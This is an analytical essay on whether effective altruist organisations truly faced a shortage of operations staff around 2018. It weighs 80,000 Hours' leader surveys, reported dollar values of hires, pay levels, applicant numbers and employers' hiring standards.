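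If an adviser announces that a skill is scarce and then asks the same small circle three months later which skills it needs, any agreement partly repeats the adviser's own claim. The charity warned that the previous year's results might have primed leaders when they put a dollar value on their recent hires. Similar priming could have affected their answers about skills.

Organisations were also growing, which may have increased their need for operations staff. CEA, for example, was advertising operations jobs that same month. Both explanations could be true, and the survey cannot separate them. Repeating the 2017 survey just before the article came out would have been much more useful.

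80,000 Hours gave as its key finding that the answers had "not changed very much" in 12 months, and said that this made it more confident in the 2017 survey. Yet it also described the rise of operations, from somewhere near the middle of the ranking, as one of the most notable changes. The key finding is about right for most other skills but wrong for operations, and that difference mattered most to readers who were thinking of retraining. The charity concluded that the needs looked stable, so it could be worth building up skills in these areas for the long run, but the next year operations fell more than any other skill.

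### Who answered

Robert Wiblin, who chose the sample in 2017, said he had tried to include every organisation with full-time staff that had helped to found the movement, or whose founders or leaders identified strongly with it. When 80,000 Hours (2017) announced the results on the EA Forum, Jacy Reese, who had taken the survey, objected in the comments that it should not be treated as a general survey of leaders. By his count, 14 respondents worked on supporting the movement as a whole, 12.5 on the long-term future, 3 on poverty and 1.5 on animals.

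Reese was mainly worried about the survey's findings on the best causes, but his point also applies to operations. A charity that buys malaria nets may have quite different staffing problems from a group that runs conferences or a research institute inside a university. In 2018, 80,000 Hours separately approached animal charities, and one comment from them named management and operational skills as the most lacking in their field. This suggests the need was not limited to the main sample, though it is only one comment.

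The surveys also give no separate result for AI safety. Seven of the 37 respondents in 2018 worked at AI Impacts, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, DeepMind, FHI, MIRI or OpenAI, which would have been too few to support much of a conclusion even if the charity had reported their answers separately.

Some employers had several respondents, so two colleagues could both be reporting the same unfilled job. In 2017, five respondents came from Open Philanthropy and three each from CEA, FHI and 80,000 Hours. Only ten people chose operations for their own organisation that year, so all ten could have come from three or four employers, one of which was trying to hire a director of operations. By 2019, the same four organisations supplied 16 of the 33 respondents.

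When 80,000 Hours gave each organisation a single vote on which causes were most effective, its conclusions barely changed. It did not publish the same check for skills, where the check matters more because colleagues who disagree about causes still share an employer's vacancies.

The response rate also fell. Six of the 44 people asked in 2017 did not answer, and 18 of the 55 asked in 2018 did not. At the extreme, if all six would have chosen operations and none of the 18 would have, the shares would be 16 of 44 and 20 of 55, both 36%, and the rise would disappear. Nothing suggests that the people who didn't answer were so different, but in samples this small, even a few missing answers can noticeably change the shares.

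The guest list also changed between 2018 and 2019. CEA staff chose whom to invite in 2019, with three of them voting on each name, and looked for people who could help shape the movement's direction. Rethink Charity and LessWrong, which both had respondents in 2018, were not invited. Some 2019 respondents were other staff, donors or advisers rather than leaders.

Finally, many people answered quickly, and 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the results would often be gut reactions. On one of the harder questions in 2017, many respondents gave 1/x instead of x. Ticking "operations" is much easier, so there were probably few outright mistakes, but people in a hurry may have picked whatever came to mind first. After the 2018 survey, the charity expected either to write new questions or to interview fewer people in depth until their views settled, but the question about skills was unchanged in 2019.

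### The case for trusting the leaders

The leaders may still have been right. They ran the organisations, read the applications and saw which work was not getting done. For an outsider, asking someone who worked at FHI was about the best way to find out whether it needed an operations manager. As 80,000 Hours pointed out, the quick answers may also have drawn on years of experience.

Some of them had also asked for operations staff before the charity took up the issue. In 2016, operations came up in two of the 12 written answers that 80,000 Hours published on what the movement needed. In August 2017, seven months before the article, one leader told 80,000 Hours: "We desperately need top-notch operations people." Another asked for help finding good administrative and operations staff. A third wanted people who would be happy to stay in the same operations job for more than five years, and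 worried that organisations were selecting too heavily for people who would quickly outgrow it.

The charity filed four of that year's written comments on the movement's needs under operations, more than it filed under communication or diversity. The question was open-ended, so respondents could have written about anything. A few anonymous comments can't show how common the problem was, but they do show that the article didn't invent it, and the word "desperately" suggests more than a vague wish for a bigger team.

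The 2019 results also support the leaders' case, though less obviously. In 2017 and 2018, slightly more leaders named operations as a need of the movement than as a need of their own organisation. By 2019 they had largely stopped naming it as a need of the movement, but about half still named it as a need of their own organisation, almost the same share as in 2018.

Leaders see their own organisation's unfinished work directly, but they learn about other organisations from conversation and reading, and in 2018 that reading included 80,000 Hours. Their answers about their own organisations are therefore the better guide. Those answers suggest that the need for operations staff was more widespread than the 2017 ranking implied, and that it shrank much less in 2019 than the headline fall of 16 mentions would indicate.

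## If operations staff were worth so much, why was pay not raised?

In the 2017 and 2018 surveys, leaders also put dollar values on their staff that were far higher than most salaries. 80,000 Hours asked leaders in 2018 "how much financial compensation would you need to receive today" to make up for losing a typical recent hire, senior or junior, for three years, during which that person could not work anywhere else either. In 2017, it had asked what payment would have made up for the person becoming available three years later than they did.

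| Type of hire | Median, 2017 | Median, 2018 | Middle 80% of answers, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | $1 million | $3 million | $380,000 to $20 million |
| Junior | $250,000 | $450,000 | $60,000 to $3.2 million |

An employer stops paying someone who leaves, so in principle these sums come on top of salary. The 2018 medians work out at $150,000 a year for a junior hire and $1 million a year for a senior one. If operations staff were worth close to that much, an employer with an empty operations post could apparently double the pay on offer, fill the post and still gain.

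Because the survey combined all roles, 80,000 Hours asked two managers of operations staff for their own figures for its 2018 article. Kyle Scott, by then at BERI, valued a good operations hire at $300,000 in a junior role and $5 million in a senior one. Andrew Snyder-Beattie of FHI placed an excellent operations hire near the top of the survey's range and accepted values of several million dollars for senior staff. He added that a typical project manager at FHI raised about $1 million a year in grants.

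80,000 Hours called these estimates highly approximate. Both men were also hiring for such roles and had contributed to the article. The grant figure can at least be counted, but it overstates what the project manager added, because funders were presumably paying for the researchers' ideas too, and a weaker project manager would have raised some of the money.

### Why the figures do not price the next applicant

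The survey question was about someone the organisation had already found, trained and learned to trust. A new applicant is worth less, because the organisation still has to do all of this and the person may not work out. The 2018 wording probably widened the gap, since it was about losing a trained colleague, whereas in 2017 leaders had to imagine that the person had arrived later. This could explain part of the rise in the senior median, although the average for senior hires fell from $8.2 million to $7.4 million.

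*Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on…* (80,000 Hours, October 2018) used this difference to explain why organisations were not hiring faster. Recruiting and training take up senior staff's time, which might do more good elsewhere. A group of fewer than 30 people can absorb only so many newcomers a year, and one bad hire can undo the work of several good ones. So an organisation with two places to fill may care a lot about getting the best two people and still turn away good applicants. In the comments, the person who wrote the survey question said that asking about past hires was "probably a mistake", because the answers differ from the value of future hires by more than most readers realised.

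The time spent choosing someone cannot account for the whole gap. A member of 80,000 Hours' staff guessed, in the same comments, that it takes a month of a senior person's time, worth about five months of a junior person's. Subtracting five months out of 36, or 14%, would only lower the 2018 junior median from $450,000 to about $390,000. But a commenter who had worked in recruitment thought that training people and coming to trust them took far more resources than assessing them. He also argued that if organisations were already dividing their managers' time sensibly, one more hire was worth roughly nothing after counting that time, because otherwise they would be hiring more. They may not have been dividing it sensibly, but that would leave little reason to trust the same leaders' dollar figures.

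80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (May 2019) offered four explanations for the high values leaders reported. The leaders might be wrong. Their hires might be much better than the next-best candidates. Their organisations might raise money so easily that they put little value on more of it. And keeping someone saves the cost of a new search. The charity thought all four played a part but did not know how much each mattered.

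It illustrated the second explanation with invented figures, in which supervising any new hire takes $100,000 worth of a manager's time each year and three candidates would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 of value. Once the manager's time is subtracted, the candidates are worth $50,000, $10,000 and nothing to the employer. The best candidate produces only 36% more than the second but is worth five times as much. If operations hiring was like this, an organisation could value its operations manager highly and still gain nothing from hiring the next competent applicant. Higher pay would help only if it brought in someone like the first candidate.

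The answers from outside the main survey may fit the third explanation less well than they first seem to. In 2018 80,000 Hours put the same question to staff at animal and poverty charities. The median answers from the six who responded were $275,000 for a senior hire and $37,500 for a junior one, both less than a tenth of the main survey's medians. Yet these staff rated their organisations about as constrained by money, and about as constrained by talent, as the main group did, once the two rating scales are lined up. The sample is tiny, but if two groups feel about equally short of people and their dollar values differ tenfold, the dollar values are a poor measure of shortage.

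In the May 2019 piece, 80,000 Hours advised job seekers, funders and employers not to rely on the precise numbers, and its author thought there was a good chance they were wrong. The numbers were most relevant to recent hires who were thinking of leaving to earn money elsewhere and donate it to the same employer. 80,000 Hours still held that leaders considered their recent hires very valuable, and that some staff at these organisations had a very large impact.

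It also drafted a replacement question, in which a genie offers the leader either a sum of money for any organisations the leader likes or an applicant who beats the next-best candidate by as much as the last hire seemed to when they were chosen. This would have dealt with both hindsight and other uses of the money, but it would not have separated operations from other work. The charity's operations article still cites the 2017 medians as a reason to think the work valuable.

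### Were employers offering the going rate?

Economists tend to doubt employers who complain of a shortage. Equitable Growth's *Is there a skilled labor shortage?* argues that trouble finding workers at the wages and conditions on offer is not good evidence of a lasting lack of skills. An employer who offers $40,000 for work that pays $70,000 elsewhere will struggle to hire no matter how many people can do the job.

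In *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* (2019), Jon Behar applied this objection to effective altruist organisations. He proposed calling an organisation talent-constrained only if it offers competitive pay but still lacks the people it needs and cannot easily hire them. Behar disclosed that he worked in the movement and would benefit if it paid more.

He expected low pay to put off experienced people most. They give up more income, are more likely to have children and mortgages, and probably care less about the status and sense of belonging these jobs offer. Low pay would therefore leave employers with plenty of junior applicants and few senior ones. This fits Singh's view that only senior operations roles needed people who shared the mission.

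In a comment on Behar's post, a former manager at a nonprofit outside the movement, with around 130 staff, recalled that pay caused discontent mainly in departments where people worked long hours and had skills that businesses also wanted. Accounting seemed to have the highest turnover. This is one person's memory, but it may help explain why several effective altruist organisations had struggled to find a bookkeeper. 80,000 Hours agreed that operations pay should rise, and thought operations staff should probably earn more than equally skilled people in other roles, because the work brought less recognition and the posts were hard to fill.

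Another commenter gave Behar the usual reply, that raising pay from 60% to 90% of the market rate attracts hardly anyone new, because some people want to work for the cause so much that they would accept 60% just as readily. Behar answered that other people, with student loans or parents to support, could not consider the job at 60%. Both groups surely exist. Who was right depends on which group the missing operations managers belonged to, and the surveys had never included a question about how pay compared with what candidates could earn elsewhere.

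### Why leaders did not simply pay more

In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked some leaders what they might do if they tried to spend more on attracting talent, and whether they would raise salaries. It published 16 answers, which were about all kinds of staff.

Five of the 16 leaders mentioned the effect on existing staff. If a newcomer is paid more, colleagues will expect the same, so the employer either raises everyone's pay or puts up with resentment. One of the five added that high salaries can look bad to donors and probably would not attract the best people, since the most suitable candidates were also the most altruistic. Other leaders doubted that money could help at all. One said that qualified people "just don't really exist", and another thought the hard part was training people and coming to trust them. A few were willing to raise pay, usually along with spending more on recruitment.

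One leader's answer to a different question supports the economists. Their organisation had searched for marketing talent and found nobody, because good enough people cost more than it could pay. The leader hoped that 80,000 Hours could find someone in the movement who was motivated enough to accept a lower salary. Some of the demand for mission alignment may have been demand for skilled people who would work for less than the market rate.

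80,000 Hours illustrated the worry about fairness with an organisation of ten equally paid staff that raises everyone's salary by 10% to attract one more person. The new hire costs 1.1 times the old salary, and the rises for the other ten add up to one more old salary. The total is 2.1 times the old salary, which is expensive but far less than the values in the surveys.

One leader in the 2017 survey was much more pessimistic, and thought that 50% higher salaries might bring in 10% more hires but would raise total costs by about 30%, because everyone would need the rise. For an organisation that spends $1.4 million a year and makes five hires a year, the rise would cost $420,000 a year and bring in half an extra hire a year, or $840,000 per extra hire. That is well above the 2018 junior median of $450,000 but well below the senior median of $3 million. On these figures, raising everyone's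 pay is a bad way to hire another administrator but might be a good way to hire another director of operations.

The same leader thought that existing staff might also become 5% to 10% more productive. If the organisation's output is worth what it costs, that gain is worth $70,000 to $140,000 a year and lowers the cost of an extra hire to between $560,000 and $700,000, which is still above the junior median. But the result depends most on the estimate that higher salaries would bring in 10% more hires, which was a guess. If they brought in 30% more, each extra hire would cost $280,000 before counting any gain in productivity, and even a junior hire would look worth it.

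These calculations also assume that everyone gets the rise. Paying only the operations director an extra $50,000 a year would cost $150,000 over three years, a small fraction of even the 2017 senior median. Colleagues might resent it, but employers routinely pay some roles more than others. Fairness is therefore a rather weak reason not to pay more for a few senior operations posts, though it is a good reason not to raise all salaries for the sake of one more junior hire. If leaders believed their own figures, they should at least have tried paying more for those senior posts.

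Some organisations were not free to raise pay. 80,000 Hours noted that universities set the pay of operations staff at some academic institutes, and thought it was often too low to attract the best people. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER said that a project manager in academia needs roughly the same skills as one in business, but that the academic pay structure is fixed. He said his centre therefore struggled to hire people of the right calibre, and that someone with those skills who would work for less, out of altruism or love of the research, was a great find.

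This explanation is convincing for CSER and FHI, where managers could have valued a hire at $5 million and still been unable to offer another $10,000. It does not apply to an independent nonprofit such as MIRI. It also implies that university rules caused part of the problem at the two institutes, so more applicants from the movement could ease the problem but not remove it.

### When pay lags behind demand

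A shortage can be real while it lasts, even if higher pay would eventually end it. Economists explained how in the 1950s, when many Americans believed that their country was short of engineers. Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958), in *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, examined in what sense such a shortage could exist. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, developed the idea of a "dynamic" shortage, in which demand keeps rising before pay can catch up. Employers can then have unfilled posts for years even though pay keeps rising.

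Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, set out the mathematics for many linked kinds of work. With only one kind, the shortage starts at zero and grows towards a limit:

shortage = *e* / (*k* × *s*)

Here *e* is the number of posts that growing demand adds each year, *k* is how much employers raise pay each year for every unfilled post, and *s* is how many unfilled posts a given pay rise removes, by attracting workers and by making employers want fewer.

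Suppose, with invented figures, that demand for operations staff grows by 10 posts a year, that employers raise pay by $500 a year for each unfilled post, and that each $1,000 increase in salary reduces the number of unfilled posts by two. The shortage then settles at 10 posts. Pay rises by $5,000 a year but stays about $5,000 below the level that would fill every post. If employers instead raise pay by $1,000 a year for each unfilled post, the shortage settles at five posts, and pay still rises by $5,000 a year. If demand stops growing, the shortage fades. With the original $500 raises, only one or two of the 10 posts would still be empty after two years.

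Some of this fits operations well. Funding had increased suddenly, organisations were growing, and leaders were reluctant to raise pay, so they would have reacted slowly to a shortage. The model would also explain how a shortage could be real in 2018 and mostly gone a few years later, without anyone having been wrong about it.

The model fits the university institutes less well. If pay cannot respond at all, *k* is zero and the shortage has no limit, growing by another 10 posts every year for as long as demand grows. The model also treats a shortage as the number of jobs that employers would fill today at current pay if they could find the workers. According to the October 2018 post, many organisations did not want to hire much faster, because they lacked the managers to absorb new people. They were therefore not short of workers in Arrow's sense. Nor does the model cover an employer who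 has several competent applicants and holds out for an exceptional one.

### What happened to pay after 2018

In a dynamic shortage, pay should keep rising for as long as the shortage lasts. The Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government* recounts that the economists Blank and Stigler looked for such a rise among engineers. They found that since 1939 engineers' salaries had fallen relative to those of doctors, dentists and lawyers, and to manufacturing wages. *Science, Technology, and Government* concludes that there had been no shortage. The same test for operations would compare the pay of operations staff with that of researchers at the same organisations, year by year.

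The pay figures 80,000 Hours gave were for all roles together. In 2017 it put starting salaries at effective altruist organisations at about $50,000 in the United States. In a comment on Behar's 2019 post, an 80,000 Hours staff member said that this was out of date, and that entry-level pay at the most competitive organisations in expensive cities now ranged from about $50,000 to $80,000. He thought this matched or exceeded pay for similar work at comparable nonprofits. Pay had probably risen, but the rise may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the earlier one was typical of the whole country and the later ones were for the best-paying organisations in expensive cities.

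There is also no sign that operations pay rose faster than other pay, and a general rise may only reflect generous funders. A commenter on the forum post *Jobs at EA organizations are overpaid, here is why* thought that effective altruist organisations generally paid more than other nonprofits, but less than their staff could earn in fields such as software or consulting, and far less than the value leaders put on those staff. Another person, commenting on Behar's post, noted that if a job already drew far more good applicants than the employer needed, the employer had no obvious reason to pay more and might even be able to pay less.

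## Why did operations openings draw so many applicants?

Abraham Rowe, who hired operations staff for two remote effective altruist organisations, never noticed a shortage, so he was surprised when 80,000 Hours made operations a priority. He recalled that an opening around 2018 drew more than 50 applications that seemed worth considering, and that by early 2022 his openings regularly drew more than 100. He thought the number of highly skilled candidates in a typical round had risen from two or three to about ten.

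Rowe gave these numbers from memory, and they come from two different employers. The 2018 figure leaves out applications not worth reading, while the 2022 figure may include them, so the number of plausible applicants may not have doubled. After other people described operations posts they could not fill, Rowe added a note that unmet demand was probably higher than he had suggested. Still, an employer having two or three strong candidates for one post is hard to reconcile with a general shortage in 2018.

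### Applicant numbers

Complete records of operations hiring rounds are rare. The closest to one comes from the Effective Altruism Foundation, a charity with offices in Berlin, which advertised for an operations analyst and a research analyst in late 2018. Together, the two posts drew 66 applications in two weeks. Applicants answered 13 long questions and took a 40-minute reasoning test. Sixteen reached the work test, a sample task used to judge applicants. Seven of them were applying for the operations post, and four of those seven reached an interview. Across both posts, four people did a trial week and two received offers.

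The foundation found that the typical applicant was a worse fit than it had expected, but the best applicants were a better fit. Two of the four people who reached the trial week applied only because the foundation persuaded them to, so even an employer with 66 applications could have been short of good candidates.

Research jobs drew more applicants than operations jobs. Many hundreds of people applied to be research analysts at Open Philanthropy in 2018. According to *A naive analysis on if EA is talent constrained*, more than 100 of them had strong CVs and shared Open Philanthropy's aims, and the organisation interviewed 59, offered 17 a trial and hired five. This is good evidence that able people wanted to work there, but little evidence of how many could run a payroll or a conference.

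The largest number comes from a forum debate in July 2025. In *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, Ball (2025) reported applying for about 25 jobs since January, most of which had 300 to 400 applicants. One listing, at Open Philanthropy, had more than 1,200. A commenter replied that over 800 of those applications were nonsense or took almost no effort, because some people use automated tools to apply for everything. The commenter did not explain how they knew this, but even if they were right, up to 400 serious applications could remain. Ball accepted that many applications would be junk but thought there were still plenty of good applicants.

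| Employer and date | Role | Applications | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowe's employer, around 2018 | Operations | More than 50 worth a look | Two or three strong candidates |
| Rowe's employer, 2022 | Operations | Regularly more than 100 | About ten strong candidates |
| Effective Altruism Foundation, 2018 | One operations post and one research post | 66 in total | 16 work tests, 10 interviews, 4 trials, 2 offers |
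| Open Philanthropy, 2018 | Research | Many hundreds | 59 interviews, 17 trial offers, 5 hires |
| 80,000 Hours, five rounds before July 2025 | Not stated | 91 to 137 per round | Not stated |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Not stated | More than 1,200 | Not stated |

Only the first two rows are purely about operations, and both come from one man's memory. They show that some operations openings drew many applicants, but not that most did.

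*After one year of applying for EA jobs*, a pseudonymous account published in February 2019, describes 20 job applications made in 12 months, none of which led to an offer. At least eight were for operations work in a broad sense, including chief of staff to the philosopher Will MacAskill and project manager at FHI. The applicant, who had ranked 16th out of about 6,000 German medical students, withdrew from two of those eight and reached the final stage in four of the other six. By their own estimates, they spent 114 hours on the eight applications.

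A commenter on the same post had spent about five months applying, mostly for operations jobs, after CEA invited them to an event for people interested in operations. The commenter found that CEA had about as many openings as people in its final trial. The Center for Human-Compatible AI offered them a job as a communications and executive assistant after two interviews, apparently because it had very few candidates, but they took a job at CEA instead. So in the same year, some jobs had several finalists the employer could happily have hired, while others had hardly any candidates.

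### Where the applicants came from

The 2019 EA Survey, run by Rethink Charity, found 607 respondents who had never worked at an effective altruist organisation but had applied to one or planned to work at one. Another 296 had worked at one at some point, and 207 worked at one at the time.

If a fifth of those 207 jobs came open in a year, there would be about 41 openings, or one for every 15 candidates. If each candidate applied for five of them, each opening would draw about 74 applications on average, which is close to the numbers Rowe remembered. The turnover rate and the five applications are invented, some of the 607 had only planned to apply, and the survey missed many staff and many applicants. But the calculation suggests that a general surplus of people who wanted to work at these organisations could have filled operations hiring rounds, even if few of them had a particular talent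 for operations.

Of the 1,206 survey respondents who named fields in which they had at least three years of work or graduate study, 131 (11%) named operations. Among those who had worked at effective altruist organisations, the share was 24%. Rethink Charity suggested that this might mean candidates were short of operations skills. It might also just mean that people gained the experience after an organisation hired them.

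#### Public advice and job boards

*After one year of applying for EA jobs* is a first-person account by an applicant who had read most of 80,000 Hours' advice, gone to several conferences and talked to dozens of people. The applicant came away believing that employers were very short of talent and that a job would be easy to get. They blamed themselves for this mistake, but thought it was an easy one to make. More than one person had seriously encouraged them to apply to run operations at Open Philanthropy, a post that went to someone who had led operations for Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign.

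80,000 Hours also emailed the author about openings at effective altruist organisations, but never about biosecurity jobs, which the author would have applied for. Some employers' invitations to apply looked personal, and a friend of the author took one to be almost a job offer. Open Philanthropy's recruiter replied that its own invitations were only lightly personalised.

Applicant numbers are hard to interpret as evidence about the original claim, because when a well-known adviser says a skill is scarce, people will apply whether or not the adviser is right. The operations article itself probably drew some of the applicants after March 2018. Rowe recalls his 50 applicants only as "around 2018", so they could have come before or after the article.

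#### Few openings

Employers were also slow to create jobs. Before it advertised, the Effective Altruism Foundation listed the important operations tasks that nobody was getting round to and found enough work for one and a half people, but it advertised for only one. It advised other young nonprofits to hire slowly, only when they absolutely had to, and to hire nobody if they could not find a great candidate. This is a sensible way to protect a small team, but it means that work can pile up even when many people are applying to do it.

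#### No specialist training needed

A doctor with no machine learning background cannot realistically apply for a job building AI systems, but can apply to be a project manager. Todd and Duda had told readers that they needed no operations experience, and many junior posts were open to beginners. One manager who hired for a junior operations role in 2022 told rejected applicants that recent graduates could have mentioned organising a group trip or helping a friend with a visa application.

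Operations jobs don't require a particular degree, which greatly widens the pool of applicants but also makes applications harder to sort. A research institute hiring an economist can quickly reject most applicants on their qualifications, but if it wants good judgement and attention to detail, it has to find some way to test for them.

#### The appeal of the employers

*After one year of applying for EA jobs* is by an applicant for whom working at a major effective altruist organisation would have felt like "Yes, I have made it now." The applicant's other options, such as studying machine learning, seemed to require working hard for some time before perhaps contributing something. A commenter from an ordinary background thought a machine learning job at Google sounded about as attainable as becoming an astronaut. Working at a nice nonprofit with people who shared the commenter's unusual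 values sounded doable, which made failing hurt more.

Operations was an obvious way into these organisations for people who felt like this. Some of them presumably cared more about working there than about operations itself, which would help explain why the median applicant disappointed the Effective Altruism Foundation.

#### Many applications from each person

The same people are also counted as applicants for many different openings. In the 2025 debate, a man with three doctorates told Ball that he had applied for almost 50 positions at 30 organisations in two years. If 100 people compete for 20 jobs and each applies for ten, each job gets 50 applications on average, although there are only five people per job. If the odds discourage them and they each apply for all 20, each job gets 100 applications without anyone new entering the market.

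### Remote employers and expensive cities

Rowe suspected that other employers struggled when he did not because both of his organisations were fully remote. An operations job in San Francisco or London paid rather little for such an expensive city, and a student willing to live there could earn far more in a technical role. A remote employer could also hire people everywhere else, where the same salary was worth much more. Rowe guessed that there were far fewer effective altruists per job in the San Francisco Bay Area and Oxford than outside such hubs. He noticed that most of the employers said to be struggling in early 2022 seemed to be hiring only in the Bay Area.

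This is plausible, and it would reconcile his experience with the complaints from FHI and MIRI. But location cannot explain everything. The Effective Altruism Foundation attracted good finalists to Berlin, which was not one of the movement's main hubs. *After one year of applying for EA jobs* reports several final-round rejections for posts in Oxford, so at least some Oxford employers had a choice of candidates.

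Rowe's employers may have been unusual in other ways. One was Rethink Priorities, which does research on many causes, including animal welfare. Rowe agreed that this let it recruit people with a wide range of interests, and a commenter suggested that the broader animal movement might contain more people with operations skills. *A naive analysis on if EA is talent constrained* reports that Peter Hurford, a co-founder of Rethink Priorities' parent charity, said in 2019 that he had no problem finding junior staff and was turning down strong senior applicants. His account supports Rowe's, but since they were partly describing the same employer, it is weak evidence that others found hiring as easy. A better test would be for one organisation to advertise the same operations job twice at the same pay, once as remote and once as office-based, and compare the number of strong applicants.

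### How a queue can coexist with a shortage

As an invented example, suppose 200 people apply for an operations job and ten of them could do it well. A work test passes 80% of the suitable people and 10% of the rest. The employer then has 27 people to interview, of whom eight are suitable and 19 are not.

If a popular article brings in another 200 applicants, none of them suitable, 20 more people pass the test. That makes 47, but still only eight who could do the job. The share of suitable people among those who pass drops from 30% to 17%. The employer has to assess twice as many applications and has nobody better to hire.

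If there is only one vacancy, eight suitable people are plenty. But suppose ten employers have 12 such vacancies between them, and the same 400 people apply to all of them. Each employer sees many applicants, including several good ones, but there are only ten good people in total for the 12 posts, so at least two posts will stay empty or go to someone unsuitable. An applicant sees hundreds of rivals and concludes that there is no shortage, while an employer whose favourite candidates keep taking other jobs concludes that there is one.

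Open Philanthropy's recruiter told applicants not to worry about wasting the organisation's time, because it could always drop a larger share of them at each stage. In the same discussion, MIRI strongly agreed. This protects staff time, but the employer can miss suitable people. If the employer in the example can interview only 27 people and picks them at random from the 47 who passed the test, it will on average interview between four and five suitable people instead of eight. It could make the test harder, but that would probably also reject some suitable people.

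### Unable to judge, or just choosy?

*EA is vetting-constrained*, a March 2019 forum post mainly about grantmakers, argued that the movement had plenty of money and able people, but too few people who could judge whom to fund. Its author estimated that 10 to 20 budding organisations wanted to expand and hire, and thought that overworked grantmakers funded established groups because they seemed safer. One new organisation had approached at least four grantmakers. Three deferred to the fourth, which kept postponing its decision. If cases like this were common, they would have kept the number of jobs down.

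The post also gave a rival explanation, that grantmakers had assessed the new groups and found them below standard. Funders who replied mostly favoured something closer to this. One fund manager said they had received fewer applications than expected and could have spent more time on each. The fund supported about a quarter of the applications, and about half clearly fell short. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy thought the real problem was that the remaining projects took more effort to understand, advise or reshape, and suspected that lowering the standard for funding would be bad for the world.

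The same two explanations apply to employers, though the first is less convincing there. Testing whether someone can plan an event is easier than testing whether an untried organisation will succeed, but it still takes a lot of time. The Effective Altruism Foundation spent about 400 staff hours on hiring for its two posts, though it expected a later round to take about 250. In November 2025 Rowe, who had helped to run several dozen hiring rounds for around 15 organisations, estimated that hiring someone to report to him took 50 to 60 hours of his own time and about as much of his colleagues' time. He wrote in Good Structures' *Recruitment is extremely important and impactful* that organisations had hundreds or thousands of candidates for each role and were still often unhappy with the choice.

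Rowe also found it very hard to hire good recruiters. Hiring is itself operations work, so a shortage of people who can run it well is a shortage of operations talent, and having many applicants makes it worse. Ridsdale, who manages recruiting at CEA, replied that CEA was adding recruiting staff to keep up with its hiring.

In the February 2026 debate that Nick started, the manager of 80,000 Hours' job board gave two reasons why people with great credentials were not getting jobs. They often lacked the particular skills and background knowledge that a role required, and organisations often lacked the managers to take on more staff. Nick answered that an employer with 300 good applicants will choose whoever can start work with the least supervision. He said that technology companies that urgently needed staff during the pandemic had hired people who were not a perfect fit and trained them.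 If effective altruist organisations did not do the same, he argued, perhaps they did not need people so badly.

The comparison is a fair challenge, but small organisations have more to lose from a bad hire, who would be a tenth of the staff in a team of ten. Another participant in the debate made a similar point about Google, which had almost 50,000 staff in 2013 and was large enough to take risks on individual hires.

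There is more direct evidence that employers sometimes asked for more than the job required. In *Why you might be getting rejected from (junior) operations jobs*, Nathan (2024) told applicants that their work tests should be very good, even if less polished work would be enough on most days in the job. He explained that operations staff occasionally have to produce polished work for senior people or the public. That is a reason for a strict test, but it will also turn away people who would have done most of the job well.

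#### When choosiness pays

Being choosy makes sense if the best candidate is much better than the next. In a 2024 survey of leaders of organisations that support the movement, the median estimate of the gap in value between an employer's first and second choices was $50,000 for junior staff and $225,000 for senior staff. Ball gave these figures little weight because only seven people answered and they might have shared the same assumptions. One commenter calculated that the gap was about a third of a position's total value, so an employer would be about as happy with its first choice working two-thirds of the week as with its second choice working full time. The commenter found that hard to believe for most jobs.

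Even if the gap is real, an employer gains from it only if it can tell which candidate is better. Suppose the gap is $50,000 and the employer spends 100 hours of staff time, at $50 an hour, choosing between its top two candidates for a junior job. If it picks the better one 70% of the time, compared with 50% by tossing a coin, it gains $10,000 on average for the $5,000 it spent. If it picks the better one only 55% of the time, it gains $2,500 and would have done better to toss the coin. The same commenter doubted that hiring rounds were more reliable than the SAT, the American university admissions test, which cannot reliably pick out the best student from a large group of good ones.

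#### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

A failed search is better evidence of difficulty hiring than a large number of applicants, but it does not show which explanation is right. Animal Advocacy Careers published about 3,000 jobs of many kinds in the animal movement between 2021 and 2024. One of its staff told Ball that employers re-advertised 18% of the roughly 380 jobs it considered high-impact, and 2.5% of the others. Employers might have re-advertised because nobody suitable applied, because they missed someone suitable, or because they rejected several suitable people and hoped for someone better.

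Reviewing the same applications again with twice the staff hours would help show whether an employer had lacked the capacity to assess applicants or had been choosy. If it then found several people it wanted to hire, capacity had been the problem. An employer that already knew its second and third choices could do the job, but left the post empty anyway, was being choosy. Employers could also have two teams score the same applicants separately. If the teams often disagreed about who was best, the employer would be gaining less from its high standards than it thought.

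The most useful evidence would be what happened to the applicants who were rejected. If many later did excellent operations work elsewhere, employers had either failed to recognise them or set the bar too high. The commenter whom CEA hired in 2018 is one encouraging case. Open Philanthropy filled its own operations post before the commenter had finished its hiring process, but it had already passed their name to CEA. In several dozen hiring rounds, however, Rowe had rarely seen an organisation check how its rejected candidates later performed.

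## Which operations roles were hard to fill, and was hiring the main problem?

Employers may have had many applicants and still complained of a shortage partly because "operations" covers such different jobs. Effective altruists use the word both for booking flights and for running an organisation from day to day. An employer could have 100 applicants for a job booking flights and still find nobody suitable to run the organisation.

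In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects, invited applications for projects such as a web app that could solve an operations bottleneck at organisations working on existential risk. When someone asked whether any organisation had requested such an app, one of the fund's managers replied that they disliked the "operations bottleneck" framing because they had never seen anyone use "operations" consistently. The manager said people applied the word to many skills that barely overlapped, often for difficult tasks that they hoped someone would do with little autonomy and fairly low pay. The manager agreed that organisations needed particular skills, but did not think they all lacked one general operations skill.

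If that is right, the survey results are harder to use. Twenty leaders said in 2018 that their organisations would need more operations talent. Some may have wanted an accountant, others an events organiser or an assistant, and hiring an events organiser does little for an institute that needs an accountant. Evjen, who ran EA Norway, the movement's national group, found a similar spread when she surveyed five people in operations jobs. Between them, they looked for experience with legal issues, personnel, finance, leadership and project management.

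Small organisations have a reason to combine these jobs, though. In a forum discussion, someone who had worked at several American nonprofits outside the movement pointed out that those nonprofits also use "operations" to cover administration, finance, personnel and legal compliance. At a small nonprofit, each of these may be too little work for a full-time job, so one person does them all.

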